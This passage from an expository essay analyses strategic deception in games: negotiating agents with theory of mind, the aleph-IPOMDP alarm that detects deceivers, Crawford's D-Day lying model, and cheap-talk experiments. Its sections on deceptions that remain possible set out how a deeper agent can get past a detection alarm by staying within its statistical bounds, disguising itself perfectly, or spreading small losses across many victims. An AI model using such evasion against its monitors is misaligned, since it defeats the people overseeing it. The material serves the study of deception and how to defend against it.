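To estimate how deeply the students reasoned, the researchers had a ToM3 agent compare each student's offers with the offers that ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 agents would have made. The students' offers looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning, and they looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when the students faced the ToM2 agent. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that a partner who reasoned more deeply encouraged the students to do the same, even though nobody had told the students that their partner's depth would change.

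The result is interesting because people in one-shot games seldom seem to reason this deeply, but there are reasons to doubt it. The ToM3 agent started out most confident that a student was using second-order reasoning, which may have inflated that estimate in all three blocks. That starting confidence can't explain why the estimate was higher against the ToM2 agent, since the order of the blocks varied, but the different boards might. If the boards used with the ToM2 agent happened to favor demanding first offers, students could have looked like second-order reasoners without considering what Alex believed about them.

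Other results in Broers's thesis also give little sign of deeper reasoning. The students spent no longer on games against the ToM2 agent (53 seconds on average) than on games against the ToM0 agent (55 seconds). Those whose offers looked more second-order didn't score significantly higher overall. Only the estimate for zero-order reasoning was associated with higher scores, though it was low for all the students.

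De Weerd and colleagues suggest that people could train by negotiating with such agents. The experiment offers little evidence that people learned from it. Most students' scores rose somewhat over the 24 games, but the scores varied so much that Broers doesn't conclude the students improved.

She also tested whether practice in a different game would help. Before negotiating, 14 of the students played versions of marble drop that require first- and second-order reasoning. In this game, two players take turns opening trapdoors to steer a marble. The other 13 students played only a version that requires no theory of mind. The two groups did about equally well in the negotiations, with average totals of 1,515 and 1,529 points. The practice may not have been enough, since the trained students got only 67% of the second-order games right. Veltman and colleagues' training experiment with the Mod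 game had a similar aim, but it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to bargaining, because that game is purely competitive.

### Telling misleading apart from informing

None of these studies measures how often a ToM2 agent misrepresents its goal. The agent makes whichever offer it expects to benefit from most, honest or not. De Weerd and Verbrugge write in their paper with Broers that ToM2 agents make offers that inform their partner about the agents' own goals. But the longer 2015 paper describes the same agents as trying to change their partner's beliefs and behaviour, which could mean either informing or misleading.

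The evidence points towards communication as the larger part of the gain. Two ToM2 agents share the proceeds about equally and have no reason to shrink the total, which would be surprising if they mostly misled each other. The ToM2 agent's first offers to the students also look more like requests for what it needed than like bluffs. Broers's figures fit four opening offers that would each have taken the agent to its goal with no more than one spare chip. (Such an offer could still hide the fact that other chips would do as well.)

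The ToM2 agent's larger share against a ToM1 partner is harder to interpret. It might come from deception, but an honest agent could also get one. If Anna shows Ben what she needs, he can build his next offer around her goal while she still isn't sure of his. He then does some of the work of finding an offer that suits her, without believing anything false.

A simulation could separate these explanations, because the ToM1 agent keeps an explicit probability for each of its partner's possible goals. After each offer from the ToM2 agent, researchers could check whether the probability of its true goal rose or fell. They could then run the same games with a ToM2 agent that never makes an offer that lowers this probability. Any extra points that the unrestricted agent earned at its partner's expense would be a fair estimate of the gain from misleading. The restricted agent's lead over a ToM1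 agent in the same position would measure the combined gain from informing its partner and planning further ahead. Repeating the games with both goals public would help separate those two effects, since neither agent would have a goal to reveal or hide.

With people, it would be enough to ask them after each offer to mark the tile they think is Alex's goal. Broers asked her participants how much they had reasoned about Alex's goal, and most said they had to some extent, but she didn't ask where they thought it was.

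## Whether a shallower agent can protect itself

A rug seller who can't imagine a shopper bluffing could still protect himself by posting fixed prices. A shopper would then gain nothing by walking away, however carefully she planned it, because the price wouldn't depend on what he thought of her. But he would also lose every customer who would have bought at a slightly lower price.

The seller would lose fewer customers if he haggled as usual and stopped only when something seemed wrong. To do that, he would have to notice a deception he can't imagine, even if the only sign is that the shopper behaves unlike anyone he knows.

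### Minimax play

In a zero-sum game, the counterpart of the fixed price is minimax play, the strategy with the best worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, this is the random play that breaks even against an opponent of any depth, because whatever the opponent throws, the player wins, loses and ties equally often:

1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 0 = 0

Nobody can mislead the player, because it doesn't act on any belief about its opponent.

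A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but it can't exploit anyone either, even an opponent who always throws rock. A compromise is possible, but it makes the player exploitable. If the player throws paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, it gains an average of 0.25 a round against the opponent who always throws rock, but loses an average of 0.25 a round to one who always throws scissors.

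Minimax play also guarantees a player only what the game is worth to it, which may be very little. In the ultimatum game, a receiver could be offered zero every time, so minimax play guarantees it nothing. A shallower agent therefore needs a different defence when bargaining.

### An alarm for unfamiliar opponents

Alon and colleagues' ℵ-IPOMDP, named after the Hebrew letter aleph, adds an alarm to an ordinary I-POMDP agent. The agent acts on its beliefs until the alarm goes off, then stops relying on them. The idea comes from computer security, where programs look for accounts that behave unlike their owners. Alon and colleagues compare a deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards can't identify it by its appearance, but they could notice that it eats without ever working.

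The alarm uses two tests to check, for each known type separately, whether that type could plausibly have behaved this way. Bayes' rule can't check this because it only compares the known types with each other.

The first is a test of typical behaviour. In its simpler version, the agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action and compares this with how often a given type would take it:

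|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ · expected share

The parameter δ sets how much deviation the agent tolerates. This version of the test is far too strict when there are few observations. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, but over 12 rounds at least one offer must appear at least twice. So even a truly random sender fails the test unless δ is at least 0.83. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change from round to round.

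Counting also ignores the order of the actions, which matters for a threshold sender that raises its offers after each refusal. For the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues therefore use file compression:

1. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers, adding one offer to each sequence every round.
2. It compresses each sequence with gzip, a standard program that shortens files by exploiting repetition, and records how much each one shrinks.
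3. It compresses the real sender's offers in the same way and checks whether the result falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the 200 simulated ones.

With δ at 0.1, the middle 80% of results pass, and with δ at 0.3, only the middle 40% do. A larger δ therefore makes this version stricter, though it makes the counting version more lenient. A sequence of one offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 would fail because it would compress much better than almost anything a random sender produces.

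The other test uses the receiver's own winnings. The receiver simulates the total reward it would have collected by now from each type, again 200 times, and checks whether its actual total falls between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. A type fails if the actual total is too high or too low, although Alon and colleagues note that the test could be changed to react only to shortfalls.

The agent permanently removes a type from the list the first time it fails either test, on the assumption that opponents don't change type during a game. The alarm goes off when no type is left.

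The agent then concludes that its opponent is deeper than it is. It can't work out the opponent's plan, but it can infer that the opponent can simulate it and so will have foreseen its response to the alarm. Alon and colleagues therefore choose a response that makes deception unprofitable. In zero-sum games, the agent switches to minimax play. In mixed-motive games, it uses a grim trigger, which in the ultimatum game means refusing every offer for the rest of the game.

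### The ultimatum game with the alarm on

In the undefended game, the DoM(1) sender posed as a random one and then offered very little. With the reward test, a sender using this disguise has to offer more, because the receiver compares its total reward with what a random sender would give it. A receiver that accepts everything from a random sender expects 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. To pass the test, the total must be between about 5.4 and 6.6 units at an ω of 0.3, or between about 4.6 and 7.4 at an ω of 0.1. A sender that offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times gives the receiver only 1.6 units, which is below both ranges.

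In Alon and colleagues' simulations, both DoM(1) senders adapt to these limits. They still pose as random, but they mix higher offers with low ones to keep the receiver's total up, and they avoid repeating themselves too much.

| Setting | What the senders do | Sender's total divided by receiver's total |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1, ω = 0.3 | Both vary their offers until the reward test ends the game | Falls by more than 40% |
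| δ = 0.3, ω = 0.3 | The sender with a threshold of 0.1 sets off the alarm after six rounds, and the other acts much as before | Also falls, but Alon and colleagues give no figure |

A 40% fall in this ratio still leaves a large gap. For a sender who would otherwise have kept 10.4 units and paid 1.6, the ratio falls from 6.5 to 3.9, so the sender still takes about 80% of the money.

How much a sender gains from its offers depends heavily on its threshold. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from offers of half or more, and if it has to offer 0.45 on average, it gains only 0.05 a round. In the simulations, this sender plays along only when both parameters are low. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 would still gain 0.45 a round from the same offers, so it keeps up the disguise for as long as it benefits from doing so.

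Alon and colleagues also measured the receiver's earnings under 25 combinations of δ and ω. They compared these with 0.1 a round, the payoff of a receiver that falls for the trick. Against the sender with the low threshold, most combinations raise the receiver's average, and the best one doubles it to 0.2, but some cut it by more than half. Against the sender with the high threshold, the receiver earns more than 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1. At stricter settings it earns less than if it had been fooled, and the sender also earns much less. Much of the fairer split therefore comes from the sender earning less rather than the receiver earning more.

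It is hard to say which values of ω are best, because Alon and colleagues write that a small ω tightens the limits on reward, but in their algorithm a large ω does.

### False alarms

The alarm often makes the receiver wrongly break off with the random sender, which is not deceiving anyone. With both parameters at 0.1, this happens in somewhat less than half of the games, and at the strictest settings it happens nearly every time. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive".

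The design makes this almost unavoidable. A test that passes the middle 80% of results rejects about one in five random senders in any given round. The receiver runs two such tests every round, and a single failure is permanent.

Even at low settings, false alarms reduce the receiver's average reward from a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. Against the sender with the low threshold, the alarm raises the reward by at most about 0.1. On these figures, a receiver that meets only these two kinds of sender benefits from the alarm only if deceivers outnumber random senders.

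Other harmless opponents can set off the alarm because the agent assumes that its model can fail only because of a difference in depth. But an opponent might also be more generous than expected or simpler than the types on the list, or the agent might be wrong about how simple senders behave. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce something like paranoia without any excess depth.

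They propose several improvements, including a list that covers every level below the agent's own and a graded measure of how well the opponent fits each type, instead of a pass-or-fail test. Where the players can talk, the agent could warn its opponent before retaliating. They also point out that security systems need to probe users, which their agent doesn't do. In the ultimatum game, a receiver could probe cheaply by refusing two or three offers and seeing whether the next ones change, since a truly random sender doesn't react to refusals.

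### Making the threat credible

Suppose the alarm goes off halfway through the game, and the sender would offer 0.1 in each of the six remaining rounds. If the receiver refuses all six offers, it loses 0.6 units and the sender loses 5.4. The receiver would still be better off accepting, and would do so if it could reconsider at that point. A sender that foresaw this would ignore the threat.

The ℵ-IPOMDP avoids the problem because its response is automatic. The receiver, who is the shallower agent, is committed to that response, just as Anna is committed to never swerving in the game of Chicken. The deceiver's greater depth then helps the receiver, because the deceiver can predict what will happen if it doesn't adjust and so has to do so.

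Retaliation can't deter an opponent that doesn't look ahead. A program that had learned by trial and error to open high and then offer little would keep doing so until the alarm went off, and both sides would lose the rest of the money. A threat to refuse later offers also can't deter anyone in the last round. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, comparing such a deceiver to the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who is generous until the end.

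Minimax play doesn't have this weakness. A player who switches to it in a zero-sum game protects its own payoff, so the opponent has no reason to doubt that the player will switch.

### The row and column game

Alon and colleagues test the alarm with minimax play in a zero-sum game where only one player may know the payoffs. The game is one of two, chosen at random with equal probability, and lasts 12 rounds. Each round, one player picks a row while the other picks a column. The table gives the row player's payoff, which is the column player's loss.

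| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player knows which game it is half the time, and the column player never does. Each sees the other's choices, but neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the game only from the row player's choices.

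When the row player knows the game, play depends on the depth of both players:

- A DoM(−1) row player assumes that the three columns are equally likely. In game 1, the top row then averages 2 and the bottom row 0.67, so it plays top. In game 2 it plays bottom.
- A DoM(0) column player who sees top therefore infers game 1 and plays middle. After bottom it infers game 2 and plays left. Either way, both players get zero.
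- A DoM(1) row player bluffs. In game 1 it opens with bottom, the column player infers game 2 and plays left, and the row player wins 4.
- A DoM(2) column player expects this bluff. When it sees bottom it infers game 1, plays right and wins 2.

The bluff costs the DoM(1) row player nothing as long as it works, because the two rows differ only in the right-hand column, and a deceived column player stays away from that. On average it finishes 7 points ahead of the DoM(0) column player, close to the 8 points that separate them in a round where the bluff works. (Alon and colleagues' text swaps the left and middle columns when it describes this bluff, but their payoffs imply the version given here.)

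The bluffer keeps losing to the DoM(2) column player. It believes its opponent is a DoM(0) player who has fallen for the bluff, and it treats each choice of the right-hand column as a random mistake.

The alarm helps here. The row player can't use the reward test, because it doesn't see its payoffs, but it can count the opponent's choices. A deceived DoM(0) player would nearly always choose left, so an opponent that keeps choosing right fits no type the row player knows. The row player then switches to the row with the better worst case. In game 1, the worst payoff is 0 for top and −2 for bottom, so it plays top, as an honest player would. The DoM(2) player responds with middle, and both get zero from then on.

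This protects a would-be deceiver from a deeper one, and it works by making the deceiver honest. But a row player that knows the game can guarantee itself more than zero, as a calculation from the payoffs shows. Before the first round, it should decide at random whether to play the honest row throughout, with probability 3/4, or the other row throughout, with probability 1/4. Suppose the column player knows all this and sees top. It correctly believes that it is in game 1 with probability 3/4, and its expected losses are:

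- Left: 3/4 · 4 + 1/4 · 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 · 2 − 1/4 · 2 = 1

A column player that sees top loses at least 1 a round on average, whatever it does, and the same is true if it sees bottom, with the games reversed. So a row player that bluffs in one game out of four is safe from column players of any depth. Picking the row with the best worst case gives up this advantage because it reveals which game they are playing.

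### What an uninformed player can guarantee

The DoM(0) column player needs a defence more than anyone else in this game, since it loses 4 a round when the bluff works. It could limit its loss to 2 a round by always playing right. It can do better than that in a long game, but it can't reduce the loss to zero if the row player always knows which game they are playing.

The limit follows from a theorem about repeated zero-sum games in which one player has private information. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of these games in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They proved, as *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) sets out, that such a game has a value when it repeats indefinitely. The informed player can guarantee winning at least that much per round, and the uninformed player can guarantee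 losing no more than that.

The first step in finding the value is to work out the payoff the informed player would get by acting as if it knew no more than its opponent. In the row and column game, this payoff is 0 when the column player thinks both games equally likely, and 1 when the column player gives either game a probability of 3/4. The informed player can then use its choices to shift the opponent's belief to wherever this payoff is highest, as the row player does by bluffing one time in four. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) calls this step the concavification of the function that gives the payoff for each belief. The resulting value in this game is 1 per round.

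A column player that can't model a DoM(1) opponent can therefore hold its long-run average loss to 1 against an opponent of any depth. The remaining loss comes from what the player doesn't know about the payoffs, and deeper reasoning wouldn't remove it.

In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the informed player may win somewhat more. Under some technical assumptions, the extra amount over N rounds is at most a constant times √N, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). The total extra can keep growing with the number of rounds, but the average per round shrinks towards zero.

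### Deceptions that remain possible

A deceiver that can simulate its victim can also simulate the alarm and work out how far it can go without setting it off. In the 2024 preprint, Alon and colleagues accept that a deeper agent can exploit the alarm, but reply that the alarm still leaves the deceiver less room to deceive. The figures for the ultimatum game support them. At an ω of 0.3, a sender that wants to pass for random through all 12 rounds has to pay out about 5.4 units instead of 1.6, even if it knows exactly how the alarm works.

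Alon and colleagues argue less convincingly that a deceiver must depart from typical behaviour at some point to gain. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 could gain by posing throughout as one with a threshold of 0.5. The receiver would see the behaviour it expected, so the two tests would be no more likely to flag this sender than a genuine one. Alon and colleagues concede in their discussion that their mechanism can't detect a perfect disguise. A rug seller also can't spot a rich shopper who does everything a poor one would, unless he has other evidence, such as what she paid at the next stall.

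A shallower agent also finds it hard to protect itself in a single encounter. In the apple-and-orange shopping game, the DoM(1) buyer misleads the seller with a choice that an honest buyer with different tastes would make, and the seller must set its prices before it sees any later behaviour to compare with that choice. It is similarly hard to defend against a deceiver who behaves well for a long time and cheats once, at the end. Erratic opponents also slow detection, because a wider range of behaviour is then typical.

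Finally, a deceiver can take a little at a time. At an ω of 0.3, a sender posing as random can safely underpay one receiver by about 0.57 units over 12 rounds. This total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 1,200 rounds with the same receiver it reaches about 5.7 units, or less than 0.005 units per round. But if the sender plays 12 rounds with each of 100 receivers, each receiver starts with no record of the sender, which can then withhold about 57 units in total. The receivers could reduce this to about 5.7 units by pooling their records and testing all 1,200 rounds together.

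## Whether people who reason more deeply deceive others

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies stationed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would invade France at Calais. The Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Unlike the DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game, the Allies did not have a perfect model of the Germans, who knew that an enemy might lie to them.

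Standard game theory has trouble explaining why such a lie would work. The fake army was fairly cheap and didn't commit the Allies to anything, so it was close to what economists call cheap talk, a free, non-binding message. Between enemies, cheap talk conveys no information in equilibrium. If the Allies' signals helped the Germans guess the target, the Allies would do better to send different ones, so the Germans should ignore any signal. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) explains the lie by assuming that some people on each side take only a few steps of reasoning.

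### Attack and defence

In Crawford's model, the Allies announce a target and then attack either Calais or Normandy, while the Germans choose which one to defend. An attack succeeds only if the Germans are defending the other place. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain, and success is worth more at Calais because a surprise attack is easier there. In an example from slides with the same title, Crawford (2001) sets the value of success at 1.4 at Calais and 1 in Normandy.

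If announcements carry no information, the Allies attack Calais 5 times in 12 in equilibrium, and the Germans defend Normandy 5 times in 12. Both targets are then worth the same to the Allies:

Calais: 5/12 · 1.4 ≈ 0.58

Normandy: 7/12 · 1 ≈ 0.58

Crawford's naive players reason in steps, as in the level-k model, but they start from honesty instead of random choice. A level-0 attacker tells the truth, and a level-0 defender believes it. A level-1 attacker lies because it expects the defender to believe the announcement. A level-1 defender expects this lie and assumes the opposite of the announcement. A level-2 attacker foresees that and tells the truth, which a level-2 defender believes.

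The pattern repeats at higher levels. Naive attackers are truthtellers at even levels and liars at odd levels. Naive defenders are believers at even levels and, at odd levels, "inverters" who always assume the opposite of what they hear.

All the naive attackers choose Calais. A level-0 attacker announces Calais and attacks it. The others are certain that their announcement will send the Germans to the wrong place, so they attack Calais because it is the more valuable target.

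Each side also has some sophisticated players, who know how common every type is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players. No player can see which type they are facing.

Suppose there are three liars for every truthteller and three believers for every inverter, as in one of Crawford's examples. The other shares in these tables are made up for illustration, and the averages are calculated from his payoffs.

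| Attacker | Share | Announces | Attacks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthteller | 20% | Calais | Calais | 0.21 |
| Liar | 60% | Normandy | Calais | 0.63 |
| Sophisticated | 20% | Calais | Normandy | 0.85 |

| Defender | Share | Defends after "Calais" | Defends after "Normandy" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 45% | Calais | Normandy | 1.04 |
| Inverter | 15% | Normandy | Calais | 0.28 |
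| Sophisticated | 40% | Calais | Calais | 0.20 |

A sophisticated attacker could announce Normandy and attack Calais, as the liars do, but that would fool only the believers, for an average gain of 0.45 · 1.4 = 0.63. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy gains 1 instead of 1.4 when it works, but it also works against the sophisticated defenders, for an average gain of 0.85 · 1 = 0.85. This is how Crawford explains why the Allies pretended to attack the better target and attacked the worse one, rather than the reverse.

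Among the naive players, reasoning one level deeper can help or hurt. A level-0 attacker gains 0.21, a level-1 attacker gains three times as much, and a level-2 attacker gains only 0.21 again. A level-2 defender loses nearly four times as much as a level-1 defender. If inverters were more common than believers, truthtellers would outscore liars.

The sophisticated players do best. They have an accurate estimate of whom they are likely to face, which the naive players lack. Their advantage doesn't come simply from deeper reasoning. Crawford notes that when they don't need to randomise, they can find their best strategy in at most three steps of ruling out bad options. The model therefore supports the view that judging an opponent's depth correctly matters more than reasoning deeply.

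### Whether a rational defender can be fooled

In this example, a sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" knows that the attacker is a liar and will attack Calais, so the defender protects Calais and loses nothing.

"Calais" is harder to interpret. Half the attackers who announce it are truthtellers, who will attack Calais, and half are sophisticated, who will attack Normandy. The defender's expected loss is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 if he defends Calais and 0.5 · 1.4 = 0.7 if he defends Normandy. So he defends Calais, and a sophisticated attacker gets through.

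Crawford rightly puts "fooled" in quotation marks when he describes this outcome. The sophisticated defender knows that the chance of an attack on Normandy is one half. A believer who defends Calais after the same announcement is certain that the attack will come there. Both lose the same amount to the same attacker, but only the believer has been misled. The sophisticated defender loses because he can't distinguish the attacker from the truthtellers. A historian who knew only where the Germans had put their troops couldn't tell these cases apart.

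Sophisticated attackers can pass as truthtellers only while there are enough truthtellers. If more than about 26% of attackers were sophisticated, an attack on Normandy would follow the announcement "Calais" so often that sophisticated defenders would switch to defending Normandy. Sophisticated attackers would then have to vary their announcements.

If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, lying no longer helps. Suppose they make up 60% of each side and the naive types keep their three-to-one proportions. The sophisticated attackers mix their announcements and targets so that the attack comes at Calais 5 times in 12, whatever they have announced. Every type of attacker gains 0.58 on average, and every type of defender loses 0.58. A believer does as well as any other defender because the attackers have to avoid any pattern in their announcements that sophisticated defenders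 could exploit.

At the other extreme, believers may be so common that sophisticated attackers prefer to fool only them. With three believers for every inverter, this happens once believers make up more than about 58% of defenders. Sophisticated attackers then announce Normandy and attack Calais, and sophisticated defenders lose nothing. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, claims that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated attackers attacking the better target. That is too strong, because the conditions in his earlier slides allow it, although he suggests there that so many believers may be unrealistic.

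### Misleading with the truth

A message can mislead even if it is true. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao can escape along an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to scare him away from an unguarded road, so he takes Huarong Road and Kongming catches him.

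Crawford places Kongming one level above Cao Cao. Kongming's fires misled Cao Cao in the full sense, even though they correctly showed where Kongming was. This is only a story, but it raises a difficulty for experiments, because a researcher who measured deception by counting false messages would record Kongming as honest.

### Exaggeration in the laboratory

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) studied lying in a game modelled on stock analysts who recommend shares they privately think are worthless. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a number, which may be false. The receiver then picks a number, and earns most by picking the secret number. The sender earns most if the receiver's pick is higher than the secret number by a fixed amount, called the bias. The bias is 0, 1 or 2, and both players know it.

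Each player gets 110 points minus a penalty for the distance between the receiver's pick and the pick that the player wanted:

points = 110 − 20 · distance^1.4

A player loses 20 points for being off by one and about 53 for being off by two. So this is a mixed-motive game, and the conflict grows with the bias.

The participants were 60 students at Caltech. Some played in groups of six, with a new partner each round, and others played in fixed pairs. Each game lasted 45 rounds. A camera system recorded where some senders looked on the screen and how wide their pupils were.

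When the bias was 0, the senders almost always told the truth. When it was 2, equilibrium theory predicts that messages will be useless and that receivers will ignore them and pick 3. But the messages still carried some information. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's pick was around 0.3, and payoffs were higher than in equilibrium.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports the same pattern in many other experiments over 25 years. Senders revealed less as their interests diverged from receivers', but still more than equilibrium predicts. They exaggerated by adding something to the true number, which lets receivers work back to it.

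Receivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't correct enough for senders' exaggeration. Crawford points out that when the bias was 1 or 2, they tended to pick higher numbers than would have been best for them, given how senders behaved, so the exaggeration misled them to some extent. But payoffs at the larger bias were still higher than in the equilibrium where receivers ignore every message, so receivers probably did better by trusting the messages too much than they would have by ignoring them.

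Wang and colleagues estimated the senders' depth with a level-k model that, like Crawford's, starts from honesty. They assigned each sender to the type that best fitted that sender's messages.

| Type | Share of senders | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 18% | Reports the true number |
| Level 1 | 25% | Adds the bias once |
| Level 2 | 25% | Adds the bias twice |
| Sophisticated | 14% | Best responds to how receivers really behave |
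| Equilibrium | 18% | Follows the equilibrium that reveals the most |

(Messages stop at 5, so a sender who would go higher says 5.)

The rules of the game determine how much a sender at each level earns from a given receiver. Suppose the secret number is 2 and the bias is 1, so the sender wants the receiver to pick 3. A level-0 receiver believes the message, and a level-1 receiver subtracts 1 from it.

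| Sender | Message | Sender's points if the receiver believes it | Sender's points if the receiver subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 2 | 90 | 57 |
| Level 1 | 3 | 110 | 90 |
| Level 2 | 4 | 90 | 110 |

A level-2 sender who meets a trusting receiver overshoots. The receiver picks 4, and the sender earns no more than an honest sender would. The deeper lie still does more harm than a level-1 lie, leaving the receiver with 57 points instead of 90.

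### What the senders looked at

Wang and colleagues tracked the senders' eyes because senders at different levels of reasoning need different information. A level-1 sender needs to check the payoffs for two possible receiver choices, the true number and the true number plus the bias. A level-2 sender also needs to check the payoffs for the true number plus twice the bias.

The senders' eye movements mostly fitted the reasoning levels the researchers had assigned them based on their messages. The senders also found it hard to take the receiver's point of view. They looked at payoffs for the true number about five times longer than at those for any other number, although a receiver doesn't know the true number and has to consider all five numbers. They looked at their own payoffs at least 40% longer than at the receiver's.

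Senders' pupils widened more around the time they sent a message if the lie was bigger. Pupils widen with both mental effort and stress, so this could mean that lying is hard work or that it makes people feel guilty. Wang and colleagues lean towards effort, because guilt wouldn't explain why senders at different levels looked at different payoffs. When the bias was 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs also told bigger lies (0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for the rest). If looking at someone's payoffs is a sign of caring about them, guilt should have made these senders tell smaller lies.

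Where the senders looked also revealed some of the information their messages concealed. Wang and colleagues calculate that receivers would have earned 16% to 21% more if they could have combined the message with the record of the sender's gaze. Better data is enough to outguess a liar in this way, without any deeper nesting of beliefs.

### Losing a bet that nobody lied about

People who stop reasoning too soon can also lose money when nobody sends them a message. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues (2014) with two players, here called Anna and Ben, and three equally likely states, A, B and C. Anna learns only whether the state is C, and Ben learns only whether it is A. Each then chooses to bet or pass. If both bet, they get the amounts in the table, and if either passes, both get 10.

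| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Suppose Anna learns that the state isn't C. A bet seems to be worth 15 to her, the average of 25 in state A and 5 in state B. But Ben would get nothing in state A, so he won't bet if he knows the state is A. If he bets, the state must be B and Anna gets only 5, so she should pass.

Suppose Ben learns that the state isn't A. The bet seems to be worth 17.5 to him, but if Anna has reasoned as above, she bets only in state C, where he gets 5. So he should pass too, and no bet ever takes place.

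In the experiment, about half the participants bet. Some behaved like level-1 players, who treat the other player's choice as random and so learn nothing from that player's willingness to bet. At level 2, Anna stops betting in state B, but Ben still bets because he expects Anna to reason at level 1 and therefore always bet. He passes only once he reasons at level 3.

So a third step can be useful in a game with the right structure, even though it hardly helped the Groningen agents. But no player in this game causes another to believe anything. Ben can profit from a naive Anna just by accepting a bet that she should have turned down.

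### Reading depth from the lies themselves

Wang and colleagues defined a level-2 sender as someone who adds the bias twice, and they inferred each sender's level from the size of the sender's exaggerations. It would therefore be circular to use these levels as evidence that people who reason more deeply tell bigger lies.

The same messages could have causes other than depth. A sender who has thought the whole game through but prefers not to lie would report the true number, and so count as level 0. A sender who adds 2 to every number out of habit, without considering the receiver, would count as level 2 when the bias is 1. Kongming's truthful campfires would also put him at level 0 if a researcher had no other evidence.

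The estimates could also change even if depth of reasoning didn't. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders send competing messages to the same receiver, who didn't know what either sender wanted. The senders exaggerated more over time. They may have been reasoning more deeply, or they may have been raising their claims to compete with each other. A researcher who inferred depth from exaggeration would count either one as deeper reasoning.

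Gaze is a more independent measure, and it is the best evidence in Wang and colleagues' study that the levels reflect how people think. But in the groups with changing partners, the screen didn't show senders the bias, so they had to work it out by looking at the payoffs for the true number and for the true number plus the bias. A level-1 sender needs those same payoffs, so looking at them is only weak evidence of level-1 reasoning. A level-2 sender also looks at the payoffs one bias further up, which is more informative, but this is possible only when the secret number is low enough to leave room on the scale.

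Researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring depth in a task where nobody can lie, such as guessing two thirds of the average guess, and then having the same people act as senders. They would also need to ask receivers what they thought the secret number was. If deeper reasoners left receivers with more false beliefs and earned more as a result, that would be direct evidence that depth helps people mislead others.

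### Playing against algorithms of known depth

Another way to avoid circularity is to fix the opponent's depth instead of estimating it. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play hide-and-seek against algorithms. In each of a game's 60 rounds, the algorithm hid in one of two places and the person had 1.3 seconds to guess which. The researchers recruited 29 people but excluded three from the analysis because they did very badly on a memory test.

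The participants faced four algorithms. One chose at random regardless of what the participant did, picking one of the places 65% of the time. The other three learned from the participant's choices and correspond roughly to the ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 agents of the Groningen group. Unlike those agents, the ToM1 and ToM2 algorithms estimated how fast their opponent was learning, and the ToM2 algorithm worked out whether it was facing a ToM0 or a ToM1 opponent.

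Everyone played against each algorithm twice. In one version, the instructions described a game of hide-and-seek against other players, and groups of participants sat in the same room so they would think they were playing each other. In the other version, participants chose between two slot machines, only one of which paid out each round. The algorithms and the feedback were the same in both.

| Algorithm | Presented as hide-and-seek | Presented as slot machines |
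|---|---|---|
| Random, favouring one option | People won | People won |
| ToM0 | People won | About even |
| ToM1 | People won | People lost |
| ToM2 | About even | People lost |

The score was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Averaged over the four algorithms, people scored +1.79 in hide-and-seek and −1.28 with the slot machines. Chance would not easily explain either difference from zero, but both are small. People guessed right about 51.5% of the time when they thought they were playing against somebody and 48.9% when they thought they were gambling, so the framing made a difference of about one and a half right guesses in 60.

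People also failed to take full advantage of the simplest opponent, an algorithm that chose at random but favoured one place. Someone who always chose that place would have scored +18 against it on average. In the hide-and-seek version, participants' average scores against all four algorithms add up to only about 7. They at least broke even against the other three, so they can't have scored much more than 7 against the random one.

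How people played helps explain the difference between the versions. With the slot machines, they tended to return to the machine that had just paid out and to repeat their own last choice. A ToM0 player behaves roughly this way, and a ToM1 algorithm can predict it. In hide-and-seek, people copied the opponent's last move less often and switched between the two places more often. The framing had its biggest effect against the ToM1 algorithm and no detectable effect against the random one, so people probably weren't just trying harder when they thought they had a human opponent.

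Devaine and colleagues also compared 14 models of how the participants might have learned. Models in which the player attributes beliefs to the opponent fitted best in hide-and-seek, but not with the slot machines. The same people apparently reasoned more deeply when they thought they were playing against someone.

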